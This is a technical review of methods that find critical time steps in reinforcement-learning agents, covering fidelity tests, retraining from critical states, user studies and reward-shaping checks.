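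Guo and colleagues also tried a repair that changes what the agent observes. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an adversarial opponent can make the runner fall by throwing itself on the ground. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE marked as critical in lost games raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 points. When rationale nets or attention chose the steps, the gain was about 25 points. These gains are much larger than those from patching, and EDGE's lead is also larger. But the main results do not include hiding the opponent at random steps or throughout the game, so much of the gain may have come from the runner observing less of its opponent, regardless of which steps were chosen.

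### Fine-tuning from critical states

Cheng and colleagues replaced the table with further training. They replayed an episode to the start of its most critical sequence and trained the agent from there to the end of the game. The network can then apply what it learns to similar states without needing an exact match.

For well-trained agents, the gains were again small. Using the critical steps StateMask identified raised the win rate by 1.9 points in Pong, 2.4 in both You-Shall-Not-Pass and Connect 4, and 0.5 in DouDizhu. StateMask beat the other three methods in all seven tasks that Cheng and colleagues tried, though EDGE was close in Connect 4, with a gain of 2.0.

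The poorly trained agents that Cheng and colleagues also used to test PPOMask gained far more, but the choice of explanation sometimes made little difference:

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +5.8 | +5.4 | +12.0 | +13.6 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +7.4 | +8.4 | +4.8 | +10.3 |
| Connect 4 | +24.8 | +35.8 | +36.2 | +37.6 |
| Breakthrough | +68.4 | +65.8 | +68.8 | +69.0 |

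In Breakthrough, the four methods finish within about 3 points of each other, although their attacks on a fully trained agent had very different effects. A half-trained agent would probably have improved with any further training. The comparison does not include ordinary training from the start of the game, so it does not show how much of the gain came from choosing critical states.

### RICE and its random baseline

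RICE includes both missing comparisons. Each round of retraining starts from a critical state with probability p and from a normal starting state otherwise. To find the critical state, RICE runs an episode and picks the step with the highest mask score. Cheng and colleagues found that values of p between 0.25 and 0.5 usually worked best.

RICE also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A fixed network f with random weights computes an output for each state, and a second network f̂ learns to predict it. The agent receives

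R + λ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next state and λ sets the size of the bonus. The prediction error is large in states the agent has rarely visited, and it shrinks as they become familiar. Without the bonus, an agent that has settled on a mediocre strategy may simply repeat it from the new starting point.

The table compares the agent before retraining with agents retrained by continued PPO training and by two versions of RICE. One version starts from randomly chosen states from past episodes, and the other from states the mask marks as critical. Standard deviations are in brackets, and higher is better in every task.

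| Task | Before | Continued training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 (19) | 3,639 (17) | 3,649 (39) | 3,664 (21) |
| Walker2d | 3,769 (19) | 3,966 (9) | 3,970 (6) | 3,983 (3) |
| Reacher | −5.79 (0.73) | −3.04 (0.04) | −3.11 (0.42) | −2.66 (0.03) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 (28) | 2,133 (4) | 2,132 (1) | 2,139 (3) |
| Selfish mining | 14.4 (0.2) | 14.9 (0.5) | 15.1 (0.3) | 16.6 (0.6) |
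| Network defence | −23.6 (0.3) | −23.6 (0.4) | −25.9 (2.3) | −20.0 (0.3) |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 (2.3) | 13.4 (3.1) | 11.7 (1.8) | 17.0 (1.7) |
| Malware | 42.2 (6.9) | 49.3 (8.6) | 48.6 (7.6) | 57.5 (8.7) |

In the first four tasks, which are simulated robots, random states give 86% to 94% of the improvement that critical states give. In Hopper, the remaining gap of 15 points is smaller than either standard deviation. In driving, by contrast, the gap of 5.3 points is about three times the standard deviations. The network-defence agent improves with critical states but gets worse with random ones. The malware result also favours critical states, but it is less certain because the 9-point gap is close to one standard deviation.

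So in some tasks, the states chosen by the mask are better starting points than random ones. Timing alone might explain this, because random states come from all parts of an episode, while critical ones may cluster near a particular time. Starting from random states at similar times would show whether the importance score adds anything beyond timing.

Restarting can help without any importance score. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) studied tasks that never end, where the agent normally never returns to a starting state. Adding resets at random times produced significantly better policies overall, partly because agents otherwise stayed trapped in small regions. These resets differ from RICE's, but the result is another reason to compare any restart scheme with a random one.

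### The argument that critical states are better starts

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to start from critical states. Their bound on how far the retrained agent falls short of an optimal one is proportional to

max over s of d*(s) / d̂(s),

where d*(s) measures how often an optimal agent visits state s, and d̂(s) how often the method selects it. The bound is tighter when the selected states cover those the optimal agent needs. They argue that selecting states by importance is equivalent to sampling them from a better policy than the original, and assume that a better policy covers those states better.

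The proof treats a step's importance as proportional to Q(s,a), which is not generally true. In the recorded key-and-door episode, Q is 1 at every step, but only opening the door is better than the average action. The mask also takes only the state as input. If its weight is w(s) and the original policy visits state s with frequency d(s), the reweighted policy is

w(s)d(s)π(a|s) / [w(s)d(s)] = π(a|s),

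which is the original policy. Reweighting changes how often each state comes up but not what the agent does there. The case for critical states therefore rests on the experiments.

### Overfitting to critical states

RICE also starts some training episodes from the normal initial states, because training only from critical states can damage the rest of the policy. Cheng and colleagues show this in the malware task, where an agent modifies a malicious file until a detector no longer recognises it. For each result, they report the share of 500 test runs in which the file escaped detection.

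| Training | Test starts from | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Normal start | 33.8% |
| Continued training | Normal start | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Normal start | 36.2% |
| Mixed starts | Normal start | 58.4% |
| Mixed starts and exploration bonus | Normal start | 68.2% |

An agent trained only from critical states succeeds half the time when tested from a critical state, but from a normal start it does about as well as the original agent. The comparison would be stronger if it included the original agent tested from critical states, because these may be easier places to start. The agent's actions support the overfitting explanation, though. The original agent nearly always added bytes to unused space in the file. After training from critical states, the agent nearly always changed the file's timestamp, even from a normal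 start. After training with mixed starts, it used both actions.

Training only from critical states also lowered the score in the driving task, from 10.3 to 7.6, and in the network-defence task, from −23.6 to −27.0. The same explanation helped when RICE mixed critical states with the usual starting states, so a poor retraining result doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation was wrong.

### Critical for success but not useful for learning

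Cheng and colleagues point out that restarting from a critical state teaches the agent little if it has already learned the best action there. They suggest filtering critical states by whether the policy has settled, or by the temporal-difference error, which measures how much the next step changes the agent's estimate of its return.

In the recorded key-and-door episode, for example, opening the door is critical because the other action would fail, but the agent always opens it, so there is nothing to improve. Similarly, the poorer of Pouget and colleagues' two CartPole policies needed most improvement outside the top-ranked states.

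States can also be useful for training without faithfully explaining the agent's behavior. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to pick critical states and write extra rewards for retraining the agent. Using StateMask to pick the states instead led to less effective rewards. The language model's choices were therefore more helpful for writing rewards, but this doesn't show that the agent's original return depended more on those states.

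### Critical-State RL for language models

Work on language-model agents has begun to choose training steps by how much the model can learn there. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, study models that call software tools over several turns of a conversation. They define a critical state by three conditions. A local reward must capture everything about the response that affects the final result. There must be headroom, meaning that some response would earn more than a reference policy does on average. And the expected reward must vary between the responses the model actually produces. The last condition is

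Var Q(x,a) > 0, with a drawn from the model's policy,

where x is the conversation so far and Q(x,a) is the expected local reward after response a.

Three versions of the key-and-door agent, each its own reference policy, show how these conditions differ from an ordinary importance score:

| Agent at the door | Max − min Q | Headroom | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens it half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
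| Never opens it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap between actions is the same for all three agents, but only the second meets both conditions. The third could improve the most, but it never tries the right action, so it learns nothing from its own attempts. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* weights all actions equally, which would give a variance of 0.25 in every row.

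Chen and colleagues also prove that if training can change the policy by at most a small Kullback–Leibler divergence ε, the largest possible gain in expected local reward is about √(2εV), where V is this variance. For the agent that opens the door half the time, ε = 0.01 allows a gain of about 7 percentage points.

Measuring V takes two levels of sampling. The method fixes the conversation, samples several responses, and then samples several continuations of each. This separates the total variance of the local reward z into two parts:

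Var(z|x) = Var Q(x,a) + E[Var(z|x,a)].

The second part comes from later events and doesn't show which response was better. In one group of samples from a pilot experiment, the model correctly avoided calling a tool every time, yet the reward was 0 in some samples and 1 in others. A rule that keeps any step with both successes and failures would have kept this step.

The main experiment used a version of Google's Gemma 4 on two kinds of task from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In one, a tool the model needs becomes available a turn late. In the other, the user supplies a necessary detail a turn late. The model can train on its response before the missing tool or detail arrives, or on its response afterward.

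| Missing item | Response trained | Variance | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | After (selected) | 0.027 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Tool | Before | 0.010 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Detail | Before (selected) | 0.036 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Detail | After | 0.000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

Training the selected response worked better in both tasks, and the 14-point gain is large. But two tasks are only a small test of the selection rule, since choosing at random would pick the better response in both a quarter of the time. The pilot had also favoured the later response in the missing-tool task. Chen and colleagues trained the selected responses with four random seeds but report single estimates for the alternatives, and they describe the missing-detail result as only directional.

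Finding the right step was not enough to improve accuracy. With a single reward for the whole conversation, changing only which turns the training updated barely affected accuracy on the missing-detail task. Supervised training on fixed answers at the selected turn of the missing-tool task lowered accuracy by 6 points because the model then called the tool too readily.

Chen and colleagues also discuss two other methods from 2026 that choose where to train. PivotRL takes states from expert demonstrations and keeps those in which the model usually does badly but its results vary. Critical Step Optimization resembles EDGE's repair, since it looks for changes that turn failed runs into successes. However, an expert proposes the alternative actions, and the model trains on the ones that work instead of storing them in a table.

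## Agreement with human intuition

Papers on critical time steps usually include frames from a few episodes and say that the marked steps make sense. Some also report other people's opinions. Both test plausibility, and their value depends on what people can tell from watching an agent.

### Arguments from pictures

Cheng and colleagues illustrate StateMask with frames from all ten of their games. In Pong, the mask gives high scores while the ball is approaching the agent's paddle and low scores while it is moving away. They say this aligns with human intuition. In a Connect 4 game that the agent won, the mask marks the opening move and the last two moves as important. They support the choice of opening move by citing a 1988 analysis of the game, which found that starting in the centre column usually brings an advantage. In StarCraft II, the mask gives high scores to the early steps, when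 the agent produces workers and constructs the buildings its army needs. It gives low scores to the last steps, because the enemy's army is already gone and the agent's units would destroy the remaining buildings without further orders.

Replaying episodes could test some of these interpretations. If the StarCraft II interpretation is right, random actions at the end should not change the result. The argument about Connect 4 is weaker because it concerns the game and not the agent. A centre opening may be best in theory, but this agent might beat its usual opponent from any opening. A few hundred games with a random first move would show whether it does.

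A bigger problem is that a reader can find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. In CartPole, the mask marks steps where the pole leans steeply as critical and steps where it is nearly upright as unimportant, and Cheng and colleagues explain that a small lean is still safe. In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a rod upright, the mask instead marks the steps near the top as critical, and they explain that the agent must apply force carefully there. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the mask had marked the swing instead, they could have written that the agent must first build up enough speed to reach the top.

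The pictures also cover very few episodes, usually one per game, and Cheng and colleagues do not say how they chose them. A method that marks sensible steps in only one episode out of three could still produce a convincing picture.

### Two explanations of a lost point

The EDGE and StateMask papers each include a picture of a lost Pong game. EDGE marks the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent being out of position, and they conclude from their pictures that EDGE helps people understand how an agent wins or loses. StateMask marks the steps when the ball is approaching and the agent moves its paddle too far up. Cheng and colleagues write that a different action, such as moving down, could have changed the result, and they present the picture as an explanation people can understand.

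The pictures come from different games and agents, so they don't show the methods giving conflicting results for the same point. But the methods give different kinds of information, and at most one of them identifies where the agent could still have changed the outcome.

Suppose the ball will arrive in ten steps, and the paddle is six units from where it needs to be and moves one unit per step. The agent can waste four steps and still reach the ball. If it wastes a fifth, it has five steps left to cover six units and can no longer save the point. The later miss shows that the agent has lost, but it happens too late to be the mistake. Guo and colleagues' own reading implies this, because an agent that is out of position must have gone wrong earlier.

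The key-and-door task has a similar case. If the agent does not pick up the key at step 2 or step 3, both actions fail at the door in step 4. Step 3 was therefore the last step at which the agent could have changed the result, but a viewer may well accept an explanation that marks step 4.

StateMask's picture may be the better answer, but Cheng and colleagues do not report replaying the game with a different action. Changing one action might not be enough to save the point, since a paddle six units away needs six correct moves. An investigator could instead replay the lost game from each step with a stronger player in control, and find the last step from which that player can usually save the point.

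The supplement to *StateMask* has a more convincing example from Connect 4. In a game that the agent lost, the mask marks the agent's second-to-last move, in the seventh column. Cheng and colleagues argue that after this move every last move would have lost, whereas a stone in the second column would have given the agent a chance. A player has at most seven moves per turn, so a search program could check both claims.

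### Testing claims about saliency maps

This problem had already appeared in research on feature saliency. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents, collecting 46 claims from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, researchers treated the salient parts of the screen as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

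Some of the claims could not be tested at all. One was that an agent had noticed a diver in the game Seaquest but misunderstood it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show this to be false. They recommend stating such claims in a fixed form:

{objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.

A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the objects change. Atrey and colleagues tested three such predictions on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters edit the game's state. Saliency methods, by contrast, usually blur or mask pixels, which can produce screens the game would never show.

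In Breakout, agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks. Saliency is high around the tunnel, and a well-known interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel depended heavily on the tunnel's position, with weaker saliency towards the left and stronger saliency towards the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

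In Amidar, the player fills in a board while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
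- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the three saliency methods, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was never above 0.29. Saliency could therefore account for at most about 8% of the variation in the change in reward.

The third test checked an impression from watching the game that enemies become more salient as they come closer. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. The impression was wrong, and the recorded data alone were enough to cast doubt on it.

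Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot establish an explanation by themselves. Three hypotheses in two games are enough to show that claims of this kind can fail when tested, but not that most of the other claims are false. Researchers had rarely tested such claims.

### From pixels to time steps

These results do not directly count against EDGE or StateMask, which score time steps rather than pixels. The two kinds of score can even conflict, because pixels may be highly salient at a step where the agent's action no longer matters. For example, one claim that Atrey and colleagues collected is that saliency in Pong centres on the ball after the agent has played a winning shot, when neither paddle can affect the outcome.

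Methods for time steps have an advantage because the fidelity test already changes what the agent does and measures the result. But the test checks only whether the marked steps matter, not whether an explanation of why they matter is correct. For example, random actions at the start of a StarCraft II game might cause a loss because they delay the buildings or because they send the workers away from the minerals. To find out which, an investigator could randomise only the building commands, or start the game with the buildings already in place.

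The recommended form of a claim is easy to apply to step 2 of the key-and-door task: "step 2 is critical ⇒ the agent needs the key from that step, resulting in an open door." If this is right, step 2 should lose its importance when the agent starts with the key. If the score stays high, it must come from something else.

A time step's position in the episode could mislead people, as position on the screen did in Breakout. If a method marks step 57 of a Pong game because the ball is arriving, delaying the serve by 20 steps should move the mark to step 77. EDGE's main version cannot shift its marks this way because its weights are fixed, and a picture of a single game would not show the problem.

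### Which explanation do people prefer?

In a user study, Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps highlighted according to StateMask, EDGE, Value-max and LazyMDP, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. About 29 people (71%) chose StateMask when the agent was near-optimal, and about 24 (59%) chose it when the agent was sub-optimal.

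The participants clearly preferred StateMask, which 59% of them chose, while random answers would give each of the four methods about 25%. The size of that majority is less certain. Even for a random sample of 41 people, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 74%, and these participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Of the participants, 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, and another 51% knew something about it. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise, but it would not show whether the preference extends to other episodes or games.

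Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask is better than the other methods at helping people understand an agent's policy, but their question did not measure this understanding. Participants did not have to predict what the agent would do, find its weakness or say which of two agents was better. Someone who knows football can have an intuition about which moments matter in a penalty without knowing anything about the particular kicker.

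In their study of EDGE, Guo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people with the more demanding tasks of picking out good policies and working out why a policy fails, which they call policy forensics. They report that EDGE did better than methods that explain single actions, and give the details in a supplement. This supports showing people time steps as well as features. The study did not compare EDGE with another method that scores time steps, so it does not show that EDGE marks better steps than such a method.

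### Can people judge the agent better?

The two studies by Huang and colleagues measured what people did with the critical states they saw. The first divided 72 people recruited online into six groups of about 12. Five groups saw a Pong policy's supposed critical states, with errors deliberately added to some sets. One set was correct, one lacked a critical state, two included a state that was not really critical, and one showed the policy taking a wrong action. The sixth group was told only that the policy won 95% of its games.

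People who saw the wrong action trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and were more likely to think it needed help. Sets with missing or superfluous critical states made no significant difference to these ratings. The groups who saw those sets were somewhat more inclined to take control from the policy in critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

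People noticed when the agent did something wrong but were much less sensitive to a wrong choice of states, which is the kind of error a poor importance score makes. This matters for every argument that relies on pictures of the selected states. However, groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and Huang and colleagues suggest that people may give a policy the benefit of the doubt in a game as simple as Pong. A missing state is also inherently hard to notice, because viewers have to think of it without being shown it.

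In the second study, 60 people each judged two real driving policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and one for 3,000. One group saw each policy's critical states, a second saw a minute of its driving, and a third saw how it acted in random states. The policies crashed about equally often, once every 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the less trained one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled.

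Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in particular situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one (p = 0.001). The other two groups did not make this distinction. The critical-states group also reported more trust in the stronger policy, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the control ratings were a more sensitive measure than stated trust.

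This is good evidence that critical states can help people compare policies. But participants judged the policy as a whole, so it does not show that critical states help explain why a particular episode ended as it did.

### Misplaced trust

In the driving study's seven situations where the choice of action was critical, people who had seen the critical states of either policy were less likely to take control than people in the other two groups. Seeing critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but it also raised their trust in both.

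Huang and colleagues regard this as better-calibrated trust, which may be right for the stronger policy. But the weaker policy fails in at least two of the seven situations, and a driver who is slower to intervene in those is worse off. The statistical test combines all seven situations, so it does not show whether people were slower to intervene only where the policy could handle the situation.

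Highlighted steps could have the same effect. A viewer who sees the Pong explanation mark the ball's approach may conclude that the agent understands the game. But the approach matters for almost any Pong agent, so the mark is little help in predicting whether this agent will reach the next ball, and even less help in predicting how it would play on a slightly different screen.

Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people should not trust it, because it will probably fail in situations outside its training. Someone who chose between explanation methods by their agreement with intuition would instead blame the explanation, replace it with one that matches intuition better, and never learn about the fault in the policy.

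### What intuition is good for

Intuition can still catch gross errors with little effort. A person watching Pong would immediately object to a method that marked the moments after the ball has passed the opponent's paddle as critical. The weak effect of the Value-max attack on the Pong agent is consistent with that objection.

An explanation must also be understandable to be useful. A developer may learn nothing from a list of 20 step numbers, even if the list is perfectly faithful. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the critical states may not be the best way to present them, and plan to convert the states into strategies that people can follow.

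Pictures can also be a source of hypotheses to test, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using them. Guo and colleagues compared won and lost games of the You-Shall-Not-Pass runner against the opponent that throws itself on the ground. In the lost game, EDGE gave its highest weights to the steps where the opponent was doing this. It gave those steps less weight in the won game. Guo and colleagues guessed that the opponent was distracting the runner, so they tried hiding the opponent at those steps.

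### Why a surprising score can be the most informative

A viewer learns nothing about an agent from an explanation that matches their expectations in every detail. Saliency maps can be more useful when they are surprising. In Amidar, they marked the displayed score as important, which a person would not expect because the number has no effect on the game. Changing the score made the agent play worse, so it did matter, although the maps did not show how. A panel asked to pick the most intuitive map would probably have rejected them.

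The same can happen with time steps. Suppose the action at step 1 of the key-and-door task also switches on a lamp. The lamp has nothing to do with the door, but the agent learned in training to open the door only when the lamp is lit. Replacing the action at step 1 makes the agent fail, so step 1 gets a score of 1. This score correctly reflects the agent's dependence on the lamp, which is important to know, even though people who know the task would call the score a mistake.

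Most surprises, however, are probably errors. Suppose a method marks 80% of critical steps and 10% of the others. If a viewer is 90% sure that a step is critical, a mark raises this to 99%. If the viewer gives the step only a 5% chance, a mark raises it to 30%. The surprising mark changes the viewer's opinion much more, but it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Replaying an episode with a different action can test whether a surprising step is critical. Suppose the step has a 30% probability of being critical, and that replacing the action changes the result for 90% of critical steps and appears to do so for 5% of the others. If the result changes in the replay, the probability rises to 88%. Yu and colleagues used a replay in CyberBattleSim to settle whether a surprising step had been correctly marked as critical.

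### A study that could tell insight from error

Such a study would have to record what people expect before they see any explanation. The investigator would choose episodes at random, including losses, and ask one group of people to mark the steps they think mattered. Replays would then measure the effect of each step, with reruns of the agent's original action as a control for chance. The informative steps are those on which the method and the people disagree:

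| | Replays show an effect | Replays show no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the method marks the step | Insight | The method's error |
| Only people mark the step | The method missed it | People's error |

If the steps that only the method marks have larger effects than steps that neither the method nor people mark, the method is finding steps that people overlook. Otherwise, the steps that only it marks are noise, even if it does well on the obvious ones. Zhang's 2026 study of household tasks made part of this comparison, using a language model in place of people, and found only weak agreement between the language model's judgments and the measured effects.

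A second group would then see one of three explanations, without being told which: the method's steps, random steps, or the steps the first group marked. They would predict what happens when the agent acts at random at a given moment, or choose which of two agents will win more often. Some agents should have a planted fault, like the lamp, so that the right answer is known and differs from the obvious one.

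The steps marked by the first group are the important control. They are highly plausible because people chose them, and they contain no information from the method. People may well prefer them to the method's steps. If people also predict the agent's behaviour just as accurately from these steps as from the method's, the method has added nothing to what a person could have guessed from knowing the game.

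## Agreement with the task's reward and with known critical steps

A task's reward may be a better standard for importance scores than the opinions of people watching the agent, because it does not depend on anyone's intuition. The simplest check is whether the high-scoring steps are the ones where the agent receives reward. A good method can fail this check because reward often arrives after the step that earned it.

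### When the reward arrives

In Pong, the agent receives a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, many steps after the shot that decided it. In the key-and-door task, the agent earns the reward by opening the door at step 4 but receives it at step 5, where both actions work equally well.

Penalties can also arrive late. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, trained an agent to drive a simulated taxi. The agent receives 10 for picking up a passenger, 20 for dropping the passenger off, −1 for each move and −100 for running out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic and wasting a unit of fuel. With 10 units, the agent usually skips the petrol station and finishes in about ten steps, at some risk of running out. With 9 units, it refuels first and drops the passenger off at steps 23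 to 29. If it runs out of fuel on the direct route, the penalty falls on an ordinary move, several steps after the agent chose to skip the station, when it is too late to refuel.

V and Q hide this timing because they add all future rewards into one number. Ruggeri and colleagues split the number up again:

Q(s,a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …,

where O_h is the reward expected h steps after the action. To estimate these terms, they learn a separate value for each number of steps ahead and subtract neighbouring values. At step 4 of the key-and-door task, opening the door gives O₀ = 0 and O₁ = 1, while the other action gives 0 for both. At step 5, both actions give O₀ = 1. The terms show when the reward is due, but an investigator still has to compare actions to find the step that earned it.

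That comparison needs good predictions for actions the agent rejects. Ruggeri and colleagues checked their predicted probabilities of six events, such as refuelling, against exact values. The mean squared errors were all below 0.0006, but the largest single errors were 0.12 to 0.28 for the agent's own actions and about 0.2 to 0.78 for the actions it rejected. So the predictions are accurate on average, but a comparison in a single state could be badly wrong.

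If the agent never earns the reward, the reward's timing gives no information. Cheng and colleagues tried RICE on Mountain Car, where their agent still got stuck near its starting point after a million training steps. The agent had no useful behaviour to explain, so the importance scores became meaningless, and RICE did no more than its exploration bonus would have done alone.

### Win or lose, and a point for every step

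The timing of rewards also affects what a return-predicting model learns. Guo and colleagues set up EDGE differently for Pong and CartPole:

| | Pong | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Only at the last step | 1 at every step |
| EDGE's target | Win or loss | Total reward |
| Type of prediction | One of two classes | A number |
| Importance weights | One set for each class | One set |

Every step in CartPole earns the same reward, so comparing importance scores with the reward at the same step would be pointless. When a mistake makes the pole fall, the agent loses the later rewards it would have earned by keeping the pole up, and the recording doesn't include those.

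The total reward in CartPole is the number of steps the agent survived. Guo and colleagues pad all CartPole episodes to 200 steps so that the model can process them together. If the model can tell padding from real steps, it can predict the total reward by counting the real ones, without using the pole's angle or speed. A model with equal weights at all 200 positions would then make perfect predictions but identify no critical steps. This shortcut doesn't work in Pong, where the model predicts whether the agent won or lost.

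A model's accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether it has learned the target when most episodes end the same way. In Pong, the recurrent network behind the gradient saliency baselines reached 88.9% accuracy, but Guo and colleagues found that it was completely biased towards wins and could not recognise losses. Its gradients therefore could not explain why the agent lost, which may account for part of EDGE's lead over saliency in Pong.

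A model can predict results accurately and still give poor importance scores. EDGE and the attention network both predicted 99.9% of Pong results correctly, but attacks at the steps EDGE scored as most important did far more damage than attacks at the steps the attention network scored highest.

### Moving the reward without changing the task

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, provides a more formal test. It is a way of adding rewards to speed up training without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), which can be any function of the state, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

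r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode that starts in s₁, the additions are

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero after the episode ends, only −Φ(s₁) remains. The same argument applies from any later state, so

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The Q-values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action, the advantages and the gaps between Q-values do not change.

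Suppose the designer of the key-and-door task sets Φ to 0.5 once the agent holds the key:

| Step | Reward | Shaped reward | V | Shaped V | Max − min Q | Shaped max − min Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent now receives half of its reward for taking the key. The total is still 1, and the agent's choices matter as much as before. An importance score should therefore stay the same, but V is now higher at steps 1 and 2 than at the door. At step 3, V would even be higher without the key (1) than with it (0.5).

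A different potential could produce any other ranking, because choosing Φ = V − f makes the new value function equal any function f(s) the designer wants. A ranking by V therefore depends on how the designer spread the reward over the episode, even when this doesn't change what the agent should do.

The other scores mostly pass, some of them under conditions:

| Score | Effect of shaping | Passes? |
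|---|---|---|
| V | Changes by −Φ(s) | No |
| Max − min Q, max − mean Q, lazy gap | None | Yes |
| Policy entropy | None, as the policy is fixed | Yes |
| Replacing actions, Shapley values | The returns being compared shift equally | Yes |
| StateMask and RICE objectives | The masked and original returns shift equally | Yes |
| Changes in predicted return (RUDDER) | All predictions shift equally | After step 1, if the start is fixed |
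| Weights from EDGE and AIRS | The target shifts by a constant | If the start is fixed and the model can absorb the constant |

The condition about the start matters because Φ(s₁) can differ between episodes. When it does, a model can predict the shaped return better by giving weight to the first step, which indicates how much shaping has added to the return or removed from it. Even with a fixed start, the model needs a constant term to absorb the shift. AIRS has one, but the regression formula that Guo and colleagues print for EDGE does not, so EDGE's weights might have to change.

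If an investigator kept using only the last reward as EDGE's target after shaping, a successful key-and-door episode would score 0.5, a failure with the key −0.5 and a failure without it 0. The target would then distinguish between the two kinds of failure as well as between success and failure. Using the total reward avoids this problem.

Some evaluation measures, such as StateMask's relative error, fail this test even though the scores pass it. If Φ were 0.5 from the first step of the key-and-door task, the return would fall from 1 to 0.5, and a difference of 0.1 between the masked and original agents' returns would be a relative error of 20% instead of 10%.

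These results assume exact values. To test a learned Q-function, an investigator would train a new one on the shaped rewards while keeping the agent's policy fixed. Any change in the gaps would come from error in the learned values.

Passing the test is only weak evidence for a score, because random numbers that ignore the reward would pass too. The test also does not cover extra rewards that do not follow the shaping formula. For example, the taxi's 10 points for a pickup could change which route is best, so correct importance scores might change too.

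### Labelled keys and doors

In a small task, researchers can decide in advance which steps are critical and compare a method's scores with that list. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* tests the Deep State Identifier this way. The method looks for the video frames that suffice to predict the return. The test uses a grid world with six rooms and a corridor, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The researchers labelled the states just before or after the agent opens a door or picks up a key as critical.

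The detector's F1 score was 80.3, against 69.0 for marking every state as critical. Marking everything finds every labelled state, so its F1 score depends only on p, the share of states with a label:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Marking every state as critical gives an F1 score of 69.0, which implies that about 53% of the states are critical, assuming the researchers pooled all the states. A high score is much easier to reach when so many states are critical. When the researchers varied the weights of the three training terms one at a time, the F1 score ranged from 76.4 to 83.8, about 7 to 15 points above the score for marking every state.

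The detector's average confidence in different states gives more detail:

| State just before or after | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| Opening the locked door | 87.6 |
| Opening a door with the key | 80.7 |
| Picking up the key | 78.4 |
| Opening a door without the key | 67.1 |
| Trying the locked door without the key | 50.8 |

Ordinary states averaged 53.7%, so the detector clearly separates most of the labelled events from the rest. It also scores a useless attempt to open the locked door as unimportant.

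The researchers argue that opening a door matters less when the agent has no key, and they take the detector's lower confidence there as a sign that it has learned how the key and the doors are connected. But in the layout they illustrate, a successful agent also has to open the unlocked doors. The confidence may instead be lower because failed runs often include opening doors without the key, so those states do little to predict success.

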